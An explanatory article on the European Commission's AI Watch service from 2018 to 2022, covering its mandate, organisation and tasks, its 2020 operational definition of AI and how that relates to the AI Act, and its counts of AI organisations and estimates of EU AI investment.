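# AI Watch: the European Commission's monitoring of artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2022, and what followed

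## Why the Commission set up AI Watch, and how it was organised (2018–2019)

AI Watch was the European Commission's service for monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe. The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), launched it in December 2018 to follow how the technology developed, who adopted it and what effects it had. According to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, the service operated between 2018 and 2022, and the Scientific AI Hub, a website for the Commission's own AI research, has since replaced it.

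Two parts of the Commission built AI Watch together: the Joint Research Centre (JRC), its in-house science service, and the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT or DG CNECT), its digital policy department. JRC researchers did most of the work. AI Watch had no powers over companies or governments. Its staff collected data, worked out ways to measure AI, and published reports and online dashboards for policymakers in Brussels and the member states.

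### The 2018 strategy and its investment targets

AI moved quickly up the EU's agenda in the year before the launch. In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of national governments meet, asked the Commission for a European approach to AI. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI, and the remaining member states had signed by December.

The European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It aimed to boost the EU's technological and industrial capacity and the uptake of AI, to prepare for social and economic changes, and to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework.

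Much of the strategy concerned money. Citing the consultancy McKinsey, the Commission put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It estimated that public and private spending on AI research and development in the EU totalled €4–5 billion in 2017.

The method behind that second estimate was rough. Since 2014, about 13% of the Commission's research budget for information and communication technologies had gone to AI. Officials applied a similar share to what national governments and businesses spent on research in the same technologies. Business spending made up most of the total, so the estimate depended heavily on assuming that companies divided their research budgets much as the Commission did. The Commission noted that its figure was consistent with McKinsey's.

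The Commission set two targets for combined public and private investment: at least €20 billion over the three years 2018–2020, and then €20 billion a year. It would increase its own investment through Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, by about 70%, to €1.5 billion by the end of 2020. It expected this to bring in another €2.5 billion through existing partnerships with industry. Meeting the first target also depended on member states and the rest of the private sector making similar efforts, which would raise the total to about €7 billion a year, or a little over €20 billion by the end of 2020.

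The second target changed during 2018. In April the Commission wanted more than €20 billion per year over the following decade, or at least €200 billion in total. By December it spoke of gradually raising investment to €20 billion a year during the decade, which is easier to meet because it sets no amount for the early years. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, used the stricter version when it reviewed the policy in 2024. It also judged the targets too vague and found it unclear how the member states would contribute to them.

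No one had settled what counted as investment in AI, either. The April baseline covered research and development, whereas AI Watch later included spending on skills, data and infrastructure. In December the Commission and the member states planned to identify "relevant investment parameters" during 2019, a year after the first three-year target period had begun.

### A mandate in a footnote

The April strategy already included the idea of a monitoring service, but not the name AI Watch. In a short passage on monitoring, the European Commission complained that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions". It committed to monitoring the uptake of AI across the economy, shifts in industrial value chains, societal and legal developments, and the labour market. It would also develop an AI index, and benchmark what AI systems could do to give a realistic picture of the technology.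 Several of AI Watch's later tasks came from this passage.

The name AI Watch appeared on 7 December 2018 in the Coordinated Plan, which the Commission had prepared with the member states, Norway and Switzerland over the previous six months. The plan encouraged every member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 that included investment levels and implementation measures, but left the form and content to each government. Only France, Finland, Sweden, the UK and Germany had a dedicated strategy at the time.

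The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also provided for annual monitoring of progress, and a footnote to that provision gave AI Watch its task. The service "will contribute to monitoring AI-related development" and will provide analyses to support the European AI initiative, including "AI indexes addressing all dimensions relevant for policy making".

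AI Watch's assignment was very broad and carried little authority. The member states and the Commission remained responsible for monitoring the plan, and the footnote set no budget, timetable or end date for AI Watch. The communication that accompanied the plan, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), added a more specific task. AI Watch would support the Commission and the member states in agreeing, during 2019, on common indicators for the uptake and development of AI and for the success of national strategies.

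### Who ran it, and from where

The idea for an EU observatory for AI came from DG CONNECT in 2018. *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) thanks the colleagues there who first thought of it, in particular Juha Heikkilä and Cécile Huet. Within the JRC, the Digital Economy Unit was responsible for AI Watch. Alessandro Annoni, the unit's head at the time, played a key part in the launch, and Paul Desruelle led the project. All 13 people who wrote the activity report worked in that unit.

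DG CONNECT stayed involved after the launch. In *AI Watch*, Misuraca and van Noordt (2020) describe their study of AI in public services as a collaboration with DG CONNECT's eGovernment and Trust Unit. Nativi's slide presentation, *AI Watch*, refers to a joint working group of DG CONNECT and the JRC on technical standards.

It is less clear where the work was done. The JRC has its headquarters in Brussels, and Campolongo's *Digital transformation in Europe* lists research sites in Geel, Karlsruhe, Ispra, Petten and Seville. Desruelle worked in Seville, according to his ECAI 2020 conference biography, *Paul Desruelle*. Gianluca Misuraca, who led the task on public services, also worked there. The activity report names the leaders of the other tasks but not their sites. The OECD's profile of one of these leaders, *Giuditta Prato*, names her unit but not its location.

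The project's leader and its public-services task were in Seville, but Ispra, in northern Italy, had at least some part in the work. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technology standards, reported a meeting with the JRC in Ispra on 29 May, soon after AI Watch's release, to plan long-term cooperation on mapping AI standards.

A steering group of member state representatives began work in 2019 and met twice that year. Its members advised the Commission on how to develop AI Watch, provided links to national administrations, and helped collect and validate information, for example on national AI strategies. This gave the researchers access to people who knew the policies at first hand, and it also meant that governments were checking descriptions of their own strategies.

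Desruelle and colleagues promised "an independent assessment" of AI's impacts and benefits, but AI Watch belonged to the institution whose plan it was helping to monitor, and its partner department was responsible for digital policy. JRC reports carry a notice that their scientific output does not imply a policy position of the Commission, which gives the researchers some distance. AI Watch was still less independent than an outside auditor, although none of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

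The team also worked with the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, to collect national AI strategies, which both bodies put online in February 2020. It held early talks about working with the Politecnico di Milano, the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia and a new German government observatory for AI.

### The tasks

Desruelle and colleagues divided the work into tasks, most with a named leader. The table shows the eight main tasks. Karen Fullerton led a further task, the web portal.

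| Task | What it involved | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape of AI organisations | Mapping the companies, universities, research institutes and public bodies active in AI worldwide | Giuditta De Prato |
| Technology progress | Collecting the results of AI systems on benchmark tests | Emilia Gómez |
| Uptake by sector | Following the use of AI in selected industries and regions | Massimo Craglia |
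| Robotics | Estimating Europe's share of the market | Nestor Duch Brown |
| National strategies | Gathering and comparing member states' AI policies | Alessandro Annoni, Vincent Van Roy |
| Public services | Finding examples of AI in government and developing a way to assess their effects | Gianluca Misuraca |
| AI index | Combining indicators from the other tasks in a dashboard | Giuditta De Prato |
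| Standards (from 2020) | Following the work of international standards bodies | Stefano Nativi |

The team also planned analyses of education and skills, enabling technologies such as 5G, data ecosystems and the social side of AI. The activity report's annex lists a leader for each of these except data ecosystems. Investment had no separate task, even though the Coordinated Plan's most prominent targets were sums of money. The activity report covers AI spending in its chapter on national policies.

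The first year went largely into methods, beginning with a working definition of AI. Most of the resulting reports came out in early 2020.

The team's method for studying AI uptake combined scans of the scientific and public discussion of AI, partnerships, reviews, and panels of participants whom the researchers would consult at regular intervals. To recruit these panels, the team approached three business associations: DigitalEurope, the European Digital SME Alliance, and Eurocommerce, which represents some six million retail and wholesale companies. It also made an agreement with the Italian region of Lombardy, where it hoped to hear from employers, workers, researchers and public administrations in the same local economy.

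Desruelle and colleagues acknowledged that this approach did not aim to cover every sector or to be statistically robust. Panels of this kind can show how experience with AI changes within a group of firms, but not what share of European firms use AI, which is the kind of figure a common indicator of uptake would need.

The robotics team had identified five data sources, including the International Federation of Robotics, United Nations trade data and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It had to reconcile these before anyone could calculate a European market share, and to treat industrial and service robots separately. It was also hard to identify and count the robots that contained AI.

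The index was the furthest from completion, although it was the only product that the Coordinated Plan's footnote had named. The team planned to develop it with the OECD and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI. When the activity report appeared, the methodology paper was still unfinished, and the team had not yet explored whether it made sense to combine the indicators into a single score.

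### What the task list left out

The list matches the April strategy's first aim, capacity and uptake, much better than its third, the ethical and legal framework. Nobody had the job of tracking AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm) or hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). Yet in April the European Commission had pointed to risks to safety, criminal use of AI, attacks, bias and discrimination.

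One likely reason is that the Commission had given these subjects to other bodies. A High-Level Expert Group on AI was drafting ethics guidelines, a second expert group was advising on liability, and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was to assess the challenges for producers and users of new technology. Their main task was to produce guidance and assessments, which did not fill the gap in the data.

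AI Watch gave jobs less attention than the strategy had implied. The Commission had promised to monitor the labour market, but the closest topics on AI Watch's list were skills and the social perspective. Researchers in HUMAINT, a related JRC project led by Emilia Gómez on how AI affects human behaviour, studied occupations instead. They linked the tasks in each occupation to the cognitive abilities those tasks require, and linked those abilities to areas of AI research, to estimate which abilities AI was most likely to take over.

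HUMAINT also did much of the research on risk. Its main case study on criminal justice compared human and algorithmic assessments of whether defendants in Catalonia would reoffend, and looked for the sources of discrimination. Other work covered social robots for children and AI in music. AI Watch later presented its work under five topics, one of which was trustworthy AI, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. Under that topic, AI Watch described research with HUMAINT on medicine, facial analysis and autonomous vehicles, as well as methods for evaluating bias and ensuring transparency.

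Studies like these can explain how a particular type of system treats people unfairly. The Commission would have needed a register of incidents to find out how often AI systems caused harm across Europe and whether this was increasing, but AI Watch had no plan for one in 2019.

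## The 2020 definition of AI and its relation to the AI Act

AI Watch's researchers had to define AI before they could count AI companies or compare countries. In February 2020, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) set out a definition for the whole service to use, and a second edition followed in October 2021. Between the two editions, the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, which had its own definition. The JRC has since said that its research informed the Act's terminology. Commission staff certainly knew the 2020 report, but most of the Act's wording follows the OECD's.

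### A definition made for searching

Official statistics classify businesses by industry and goods by product, and AI fits neither system. A bank, a car maker and a software company may all develop AI, but none is listed as an AI company in the statistics. AI Watch therefore had to find AI activity by searching research papers, company descriptions and similar texts. This required specific search terms, which a general description of intelligent behaviour does not provide.

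A conceptual definition explains what something is and how it differs from similar things. An operational definition, as AI Watch used the term, gives researchers a way to find and measure it, and if the definition is too wide, their counts will be too high. A legal definition determines who has to obey a law, so one that is too wide makes companies follow rules that lawmakers meant for others.

In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) class the AI Act's legal definition as conceptual because it mainly marks out what regulators have authority over. They also want an operational definition that breaks AI systems down into decision models, data and interfaces, so that regulators know where to look for problems. AI Watch's operational definition was instead a tool for counting.

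### Choosing a base definition

Samoili and colleagues began by reviewing 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and three market reports. They found most of the definitions too vague to use for measurement. Many described AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define, so they seemed more precise than they were. International standards did not yet solve this problem, because the existing definitions from the International Organization for Standardization dated from 1993 to 2015, and the three standards that its new AI committee had published by May 2019 did not define AI.

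Four features came up repeatedly in the documents:

- perceiving the environment, including the complexity of the real world;
- processing information, by collecting and interpreting data;
- making decisions, which includes reasoning, learning and acting with some autonomy;
- achieving specific goals.

The researchers based their work on the 2019 definition by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 representatives of academia, civil society and industry whom the Commission had appointed to advise it. The group described AI systems as software, possibly combined with hardware, that humans design and give a complex goal. Such a system perceives its environment by acquiring data, interprets the data, reasons about it and decides on the best action to reach the goal. It can use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model, and it can adapt its behaviour by analysing how its earlier actions affected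 the environment.

The researchers preferred the Expert Group's definition because it was the most complete. By their tally, the Commission's one-sentence definition from its 2018 strategy also had all four common features, but the Expert Group's text added more detail, for example on adaptation. The 55 documents also included the OECD's 2019 definition, which the researchers listed under decisions and goals but not under perception or information processing. The EU's lawmakers later favoured the OECD's wording over the fuller definition AI Watch had chosen.

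Samoili and colleagues accepted that their chosen definition was too technical for some uses, such as business surveys. Eurostat was already preparing a simpler definition for its 2021 survey of enterprises. This definition started from the 2018 strategy and added a list of technologies, including text mining, computer vision and machine learning. As a result, AI Watch's searches and the EU's official survey measured slightly different things.

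### The taxonomy

The base definition still contained few searchable terms, so the researchers divided AI into eight domains and 16 subdomains and assigned keywords to them.

| Domain | Subdomains | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | | |
| Reasoning | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning | expert system, fuzzy logic |
| Planning | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | genetic algorithm, gradient descent |
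| Learning | Machine learning | deep learning, neural network |
| Communication | Natural language processing | chatbot, machine translation |
| Perception | Computer vision; audio processing | face recognition, speech recognition |
| **Transversal** | | |
| Integration and interaction | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | swarm intelligence, industrial robot |
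| Services | AI services | machine learning platform, internet of things |
| Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | explainability, artificial general intelligence |

The five core domains represent the basic aims of AI research and largely follow the Expert Group's division of the field. The researchers added the three transversal domains that cut across them because AI Watch was also supposed to follow commercial applications and public debate, which an academic map of the field would not have covered.

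The categories overlap. A voice assistant, for example, may combine machine learning, language processing and audio processing. Some categories also extend beyond AI, since many robots do not use it. Samoili and colleagues did not intend the taxonomy as a rigid classification.

### How the researchers made the keyword list

The research vocabulary came from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The team searched for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. Spacing the years apart let them pick up new terms, established ones and some that had gone out of fashion.

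They then took the journals in which these articles had appeared and excluded general journals and those centred on other sciences. They collected the papers that the remaining 137 specialised journals had published in the same three years, which brought in work on AI that never used the phrase "artificial intelligence". This produced 25,600 papers with 57,850 different keywords. The team took the 300 most frequent author keywords from each year and removed the generic ones to make a first list.

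Companies do not attach keywords to descriptions of their business, so for industry the researchers extracted the most frequent single words and short phrases from these descriptions and checked by hand which were relevant. Colleagues at the JRC then merged synonyms and shortened the list, giving priority to terms that both research and industry used.

The researchers then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words by how they occur together across documents, partly to avoid experts' unintentional bias. They applied it to about 64,000 documents on research and industrial activity in AI. The method produced six topics, and the team chose only their labels: robotics, self-driving and connected vehicles, AI services, computer vision, language processing and machine learning. But the documents were already about AI, so the method could not reveal AI activity that the team's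 sources had missed.

Finally, outside specialists reviewed the list and pointed to areas the sources had covered poorly. In response, the team added terms on knowledge representation and reasoning and on AI ethics, neither of which was among the six topics. Parts of the taxonomy therefore reflect expert judgement about what AI Watch should follow rather than how often the terms occurred.

### What the search rule finds and misses

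Many of the keywords are common outside AI. "Classification" and "clustering" are also used in statistics, and "accountability" could appear in texts on many subjects. To avoid counting such texts, Samoili and colleagues singled out "intrinsic" keywords, such as deep learning, face recognition, swarm intelligence and unsupervised learning, each of which is enough to mark an activity as AI. Other keywords count only if an intrinsic one occurs with them.

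A company whose description says it sells deep learning software counts on that basis alone. A maker of ordinary industrial robots does not, because "industrial robot" is not an intrinsic keyword, but it would count if its description also mentioned deep learning. These results are sensible as long as the descriptions are accurate. However, the rule doesn't test what a company makes, so a robot manufacturer that mentions deep learning only for marketing would also count.

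The 2020 list has 41 keywords for learning and 13 for communication, but it doesn't include "large language model", the type of system behind ChatGPT, or "transformer", the neural network design behind most of these models. A company that develops large language models and describes itself only in those terms would not be counted. It would count if it also mentioned deep learning, and it might count if it mentioned "neural network", "chatbot" or "natural language generation", which are on the list, although the researchers did not specify whether these are intrinsic.

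The printed list also lacks "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" as separate keywords. If the team searched for those as well, it would have missed few language-model companies, but it would still have had no keyword to distinguish them from other companies working on language, such as translation software firms.

The list does not include the term "transformer" because it had not yet become a frequent keyword. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, the last of the three years in the Scopus sample. The team expected the field to change and planned to update the list.

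The Joint Research Centre published the second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, on 29 October 2021. It kept the combination of a taxonomy and keywords and extended the collection of definitions to 2021. It also presented other ways of dividing up AI, such as by family of algorithms, by the cognitive ability a system reproduces or by the function it performs. The new definitions included the one in the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, but the report concluded that AI Watch still needed an operational definition to set the boundaries of its analysis.

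### The wording of the Act

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Article 3(1) described an AI system as software that could generate certain outputs for objectives set by humans, and that its developers had made with at least one technique from a list in Annex I. Zanol, Buchelt and colleagues, in *What Is "AI"?*, give the list in full. It had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
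- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The definition in the Act adopted in 2024 no longer includes a list of techniques. The table compares both versions with the Expert Group's definition, which AI Watch used, and the OECD's 2019 definition. The final wording comes from *Article 3 Definitions*, an online copy of the article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

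| Element | Expert Group, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | Proposal, 2021 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing | Software, possibly also hardware | Machine-based system | Software | Machine-based system |
| Goals | A complex goal | Human-defined objectives | Human-defined objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| How it works | Perceives, interprets data, reasons, decides | Not specified | Uses a technique from Annex I | Infers from input how to generate outputs |
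| Results | The best action for the goal | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels | Only in a recital | Varying levels |
| Adaptation | Can adapt its behaviour | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | May adapt after deployment |

The 2021 proposal is much closer to the OECD's definition than to AI Watch's. The proposal and the OECD's definition both contain the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and both refer to predictions, recommendations and decisions that influence an environment. In *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, Trincado Castán (2024) identifies the same shared elements and treats the OECD's text as the most relevant precedent. The Commission added content as an output, replaced "machine-based system" with "software", and attached the list of techniques.

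The proposal most resembles AI Watch's work in Annex I, its list of AI techniques. Deep learning, expert systems, knowledge representation, inductive programming and supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning all appear there and, in nearly the same words, among AI Watch's keywords. Search and optimisation, also in Annex I, are AI Watch subdomains. The drafters may have consulted the 2020 report, but the overlap doesn't establish that they did, because these are standard textbook terms and the Expert Group had already divided AI techniques along similar lines.

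AI Watch could include broad terms in its list because many of them counted only when they appeared with an intrinsic keyword, but under the proposed AI Act, a single technique from the list in Annex I was enough to meet that part of the definition. Critics argued that the third group of techniques would bring in almost any computer program. Zanol and colleagues pointed out that Annex I could cover searchable databases and common statistical tests. According to Trincado Castán, technology companies such as Intel and IBM found the definition too broad, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was among those who found it too narrow. Supporters of a broad definition argued that ordinary software could pose the same risks as AI, so the law should focus on how people use a system.

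The final text moved even closer to the OECD's definition, which the OECD had updated in 2023. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions from over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced how they had influenced one another. It found that the Commission had adapted the OECD's earlier work in 2021 and that the adopted Act took up elements of the updated OECD definition, including explicit or implicit objectives and the idea that a system infers outputs from its input. The EU also influenced the OECD, which stated in a 2024 memorandum explaining the update that it wanted to support alignment with definitions then under discussion in the EU.

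The final Act's definition added adaptation after deployment, which brought it closer to the Expert Group's definition than the 2021 proposal was. This is weak evidence that AI Watch contributed, because it had not written the Expert Group's text. Sun and colleagues trace the OECD's approach to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which AI Watch's researchers had also reviewed, so some similarity between the OECD's work and AI Watch's was likely in any case.

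### Evidence that AI Watch influenced the Act

The clearest link between the 2020 definition and the AI Act is a footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. Officials wrote that the precise definition of AI was "highly contested" and referred readers to the 2020 AI Watch report, and to its forthcoming second edition, for an analysis of the available definitions. They then quoted the OECD's definition and went on to explain how an AI system works with a passage and a diagram from an OECD report. They used AI Watch as evidence of disagreement about the meaning of AI, but took the definition itself from the OECD. Zanol and colleagues note that the assessment raises the problem of defining AI only this once.

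Samoili and colleagues thank two members of DG CONNECT, Antonio Puente and Mariana Popova, for their comments on the 2020 report. One of the outside reviewers, Virginia Dignum, was a member of the Expert Group. AI Watch's ideas could have influenced the Commission's thinking through these contacts, but the contacts do not show that any particular phrase in the Act came from the report.

The JRC makes a stronger claim in a timeline on the AI Watch website, where it describes its role in informing the Act's terminology and risk classification as "instrumental". The site's home page has a shorter version: "Our scientific input helped to make it possible". The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) reports that early research provided vocabulary for a common definition of AI. It also reports that, between 2021 and 2023, JRC staff helped policymakers define terms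 such as "AI system", "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model", and contributed their expertise during critical stages of the negotiations.

JRC staff were in a position to know this, but the JRC was describing its own importance and did not identify a provision that changed because of its advice. Its statements also cover far more than AI Watch. Its scientists could have given useful advice throughout the negotiations without drawing on the 2020 definition.

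Some research supports the claim about advice. Fernandez Llorca, Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared how the Commission, the Parliament and the Council used "AI system" and related terms in their versions of the Act before the final political agreement. Emilia Gómez also co-wrote the 2020 report, so at least one of AI Watch's authors worked closely on the legal definition. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues argue that a definition with "content" among the outputs already covers generative AI. The adopted Act mentions content, but so did the Commission's original proposal, so the paper could not have led to its inclusion.

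In the second edition of AI Watch's report, the legal definition moved in the opposite direction, from the Commission's proposal into AI Watch's collection. The report presents the legal text as a recent development it had to take into account, and its abstract does not describe the text as a result of AI Watch's earlier work.

The Commission continued to draw on the OECD after the Act became law. In February 2025 it issued its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* to help companies determine whether their software counts as an AI system. The guidelines refer readers to the OECD's 2024 memorandum for an overview of the phases of an AI system. They are not binding, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025), and the Commission expects them to change over time. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give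 a binding interpretation of the definition.

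## Measuring AI organisations, progress and investment (2020–2022)

Once AI Watch had a definition and a keyword list, its researchers counted the organisations active in AI worldwide, tracked the performance of AI systems and estimated how much the EU invested in AI. They found that the EU had the third most organisations, after the US and China, and that its investment was rising towards the Commission's target of €20 billion a year. Both results depended heavily on patents. A 2025 paper by the OECD and the Commission used the same investment formula with different patent data. Its total for 2023 was 16 times AI Watch's highest estimate for 2020.

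### Counting AI players

The researchers called their approach the techno-economic segments (TES) method. They searched three types of sources for AI keywords:

- company descriptions, to find firms whose core business is AI;
- patent applications;
- papers from leading AI and robotics conferences.

They also searched the records of EU-funded research projects, but left these out of international comparisons.

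An "AI player" is any firm, university, research centre or government institution that appears in at least one of these sources. A company can qualify by selling AI software or by filing an AI-related patent application. To compare what countries specialise in, the researchers counted activities instead of players and used topic modelling to assign each activity to one of nine areas, such as computer vision or AI services.

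In an early version of the analysis, AI Watch collected close to 58,000 documents from 2009 to 2018 and identified 34,000 players. The full study of that period, *TES analysis of AI Worldwide Ecosystem in 2009-2018* (Samoili, Righi and colleagues, 2020), also mapped who collaborated with whom on research and patents. According to the Joint Research Centre (2020), the study confirmed the expected major roles of the US, China and the EU, which then included the UK. The team later extended the period to 2020 and removed the UK from the EU total. Using this updated data, AI Watch (2021) announced with a new version of its online dashboard that the EU had 13% of the world's AI players.

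In March 2022 the service published the index called for in the Coordinated Plan. *AI Watch Index 2021* (Righi, Pineda León and colleagues, 2022) contains 22 indicators, on subjects from robotics start-ups to the diversity of AI researchers. The table shows some of the results for 2009–2020.

| Indicator | US | China | EU27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI players | 13,770 | 11,362 | 5,933 |
| Players per €1 billion of GDP | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
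| Research institutes as a share of players | 2.6% | 12.6% | 6.0% |
| Firms with both a core business in AI and AI patents | 233 | 226 | 43 |

The UK had the highest number of players relative to GDP, at 0.98, and more than 3,000 AI firms, so its departure made the EU's total much smaller. The EU did better in research, with about as many players as the US at the leading conferences, and came second to the US in number of papers.

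### What a count of players shows

Righi and colleagues acknowledged that a small start-up and a multinational each count as one player, and that the count ignores how many patents or papers a player produces. The figure of 13,770 is therefore the number of American organisations that took some part in AI over twelve years. It does not measure their spending, their workforce or the quality of their technology. A country whose AI industry consisted of a few very large companies would rank below one with thousands of small firms.

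The ranking also depends on which sources the researchers include. More than 9,000 of China's 11,362 players were involved in patenting. Righi and colleagues warned that government subsidies and lower quality standards had inflated Chinese filings, and that reliable information on Chinese businesses was hard to collect. Without the patent data, China would probably fall behind the EU, where most AI firms qualify through their core business. Including EU-funded projects would almost double the number of EU players and bring the EU roughly level with China. The team had good reason to exclude these projects, as it had no matching data for other countries, but the EU's third place is less certain than the exact figures suggest.

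The findings on specialisation have a similar weakness. The Joint Research Centre's announcement of the *AI Watch Index* (2022) called the EU a frontrunner in AI services and robotics. The claim relied on "revealed comparative advantage", which divides an area's share of a country's AI activity by its share of AI activity worldwide. A result above 1 means the country specialises in that area. In AI services, every major country except China, Japan and South Korea scored above 2. China's patents were concentrated in other areas, such as automation, where it had 89.9% of the world's activity. These patents lowered the share of services in the world total, which raised the scores of countries with fewer patents. For industrial robots, the researchers used trade figures that combined imports with exports, so buying many foreign robots would also improve the EU's score.

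### Tracking technical progress

To follow technical progress, AI Watch built the AIcollaboratory, an online database of AI systems' test results. Each entry linked a system to the task it had attempted and how it was tested, and users could plot a benchmark's best scores over time. Desruelle and colleagues reported that a prototype was online in 2020 and that they wanted outside researchers to help fill it. It is unclear how far the database developed after that. The 2022 index had a single indicator of AI performance, which showed improvement between 2016 and 2021 on every task it covered. Growth was fastest in video analysis and language reasoning, where scores had started lowest.

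### The investment formula

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on AI, so AI Watch estimated it from national statistics. Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020), in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, took total spending in ten categories and multiplied each by an AI intensity coefficient, the share of that spending to count as AI:

**AI investment = Σ (spending in category *i* × AI intensity coefficient of category *i*)**

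They did this for each country, separately for the public and private sectors, and added up the results. Three assumptions guided their choice of categories:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so most of its value comes from its use across the economy.
- Organisations that adopt AI also have to invest in skills, data, software and new ways of working.
- Public and private investment complement each other, so the total should include both.

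The table groups the ten categories by the measure used to estimate their AI share. ICT stands for information and communication technology. The coefficients are for the higher of the two scenarios, and those marked "average" varied by country.

| Spending category | EU28 spending, 2018 | Measure of the AI share | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | €394.9 billion | AI specialists among ICT specialists, estimated from graduates | 0.9% (average) |
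| Research and development (R&D) | €338.1 billion | AI patents among the country's patents | 0.2% (average) |
| Software and databases, computer hardware, telecommunications equipment | €386.7 billion | AI patents relative to ICT patents worldwide | 0.6% |
| Organisational capital, brand, design, corporate training | €748.9 billion | AI patents among all patents worldwide | 0.1% |
| Pay of academic teachers | €79.4 billion | AI programmes among university programmes | 2.1% (average) |

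For software and equipment, the calculation is €386.7 billion × 0.6%, or about €2.3 billion. Nepelski and Sobolewski got €2.4 billion because they used the unrounded coefficient. The total for all ten categories was €8.4 billion, or 0.4% of the €1,948 billion that went into the calculation.

Using patents this way requires two more assumptions, which Nepelski and Sobolewski called "quite strong": that buyers divide their spending between AI and other products in the same proportions as the products on offer, and that the products on offer reflect the mix of patents. If 0.6% of ICT patents concern AI, the formula counts 0.6% of a hospital's software budget as AI investment, regardless of what the hospital bought.

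The researchers could not calculate confidence intervals. Their lower figure was based on patents from 2000 to 2016, and their higher figure was based on patents from 2010 to 2016, when AI was more common. The range therefore reflects the choice of period, not a margin of error.

### Three estimates and a revision

AI Watch published three sets of estimates. The last column shows what the 2022 report implies for the earlier years.

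| Year | Estimate as first published | Coverage | Published | Revised figure (EU27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €7.0–8.4 billion | EU28, with the UK | 2020 | €7.4–8.2 billion |
| 2019 | €7.9–9.0 billion | EU27 | 2021 | €10.6–12.5 billion |
| 2020 | €12.7–16 billion | EU27 | 2022 | – |

The second estimate comes from *2020 EU AI investments* (Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski, 2021) and the third from *Estimating AI Investments in the European Union* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022). Three of the 2022 report's six authors worked at DG CONNECT.

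Evas and colleagues reported that investment grew by €2.1–3.5 billion in 2020, or 20–28%. Subtracting this growth from their 2020 figures gives €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019, well above the earlier estimate. Comparing the original upper figures, €9 billion for 2019 and €16 billion for 2020, would give growth of 78%.

The main reason for the revision was a new way of estimating R&D. The earlier reports had used only AI's share of patents. Evas and colleagues averaged this with AI's share of scientific publications, because many AI technologies cannot be patented. In the 2021 report, R&D made up about 10% of investment in 2019, or €0.9 billion. The 2022 report implies about €3.9 billion for the same year. The €3 billion difference explains most of the €3.5 billion increase in the upper estimate, and newer data probably account for the rest.

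Even the revised growth rates are doubtful. Software and databases made up about 21% of the upper estimate for 2020, or €3.4 billion. That was €1.2 billion more than in 2019, which would mean that AI investment in software grew by more than half in a year. European organisations are very unlikely to have increased their software budgets by that much in the first year of the pandemic, so most of the growth must have come from a higher coefficient. Evas and colleagues thought COVID-19 was the most likely reason that growth was slower than in 2019. But their patent data ended in 2018, so the coefficients based on that data could not reflect any effect of the pandemic on AI.

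Ireland ranked third in the EU for AI investment, with just over €2 billion, partly because multinationals had moved assets and sales proceeds to their Irish subsidiaries. Evas and colleagues estimated that the US invested €21.2 billion in 2020 and the EU €10.7 billion, excluding the pay of AI specialists and academic teachers. They used the same worldwide coefficients for every country when estimating AI investment in software, equipment and most intangible assets. The higher US figures in those categories therefore reflect higher overall spending and cannot show whether the US devoted a larger share to AI.

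### Why the 2025 estimate was so much higher

In September 2025 the OECD and the Commission published *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, in which Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI investment in the EU27 was €257 billion in 2023, with a range of €220–294 billion. They took the formula, the three assumptions and the ten spending categories from Nepelski and Sobolewski. They attributed their higher figures to a broad definition of AI and a new way of identifying AI patents.

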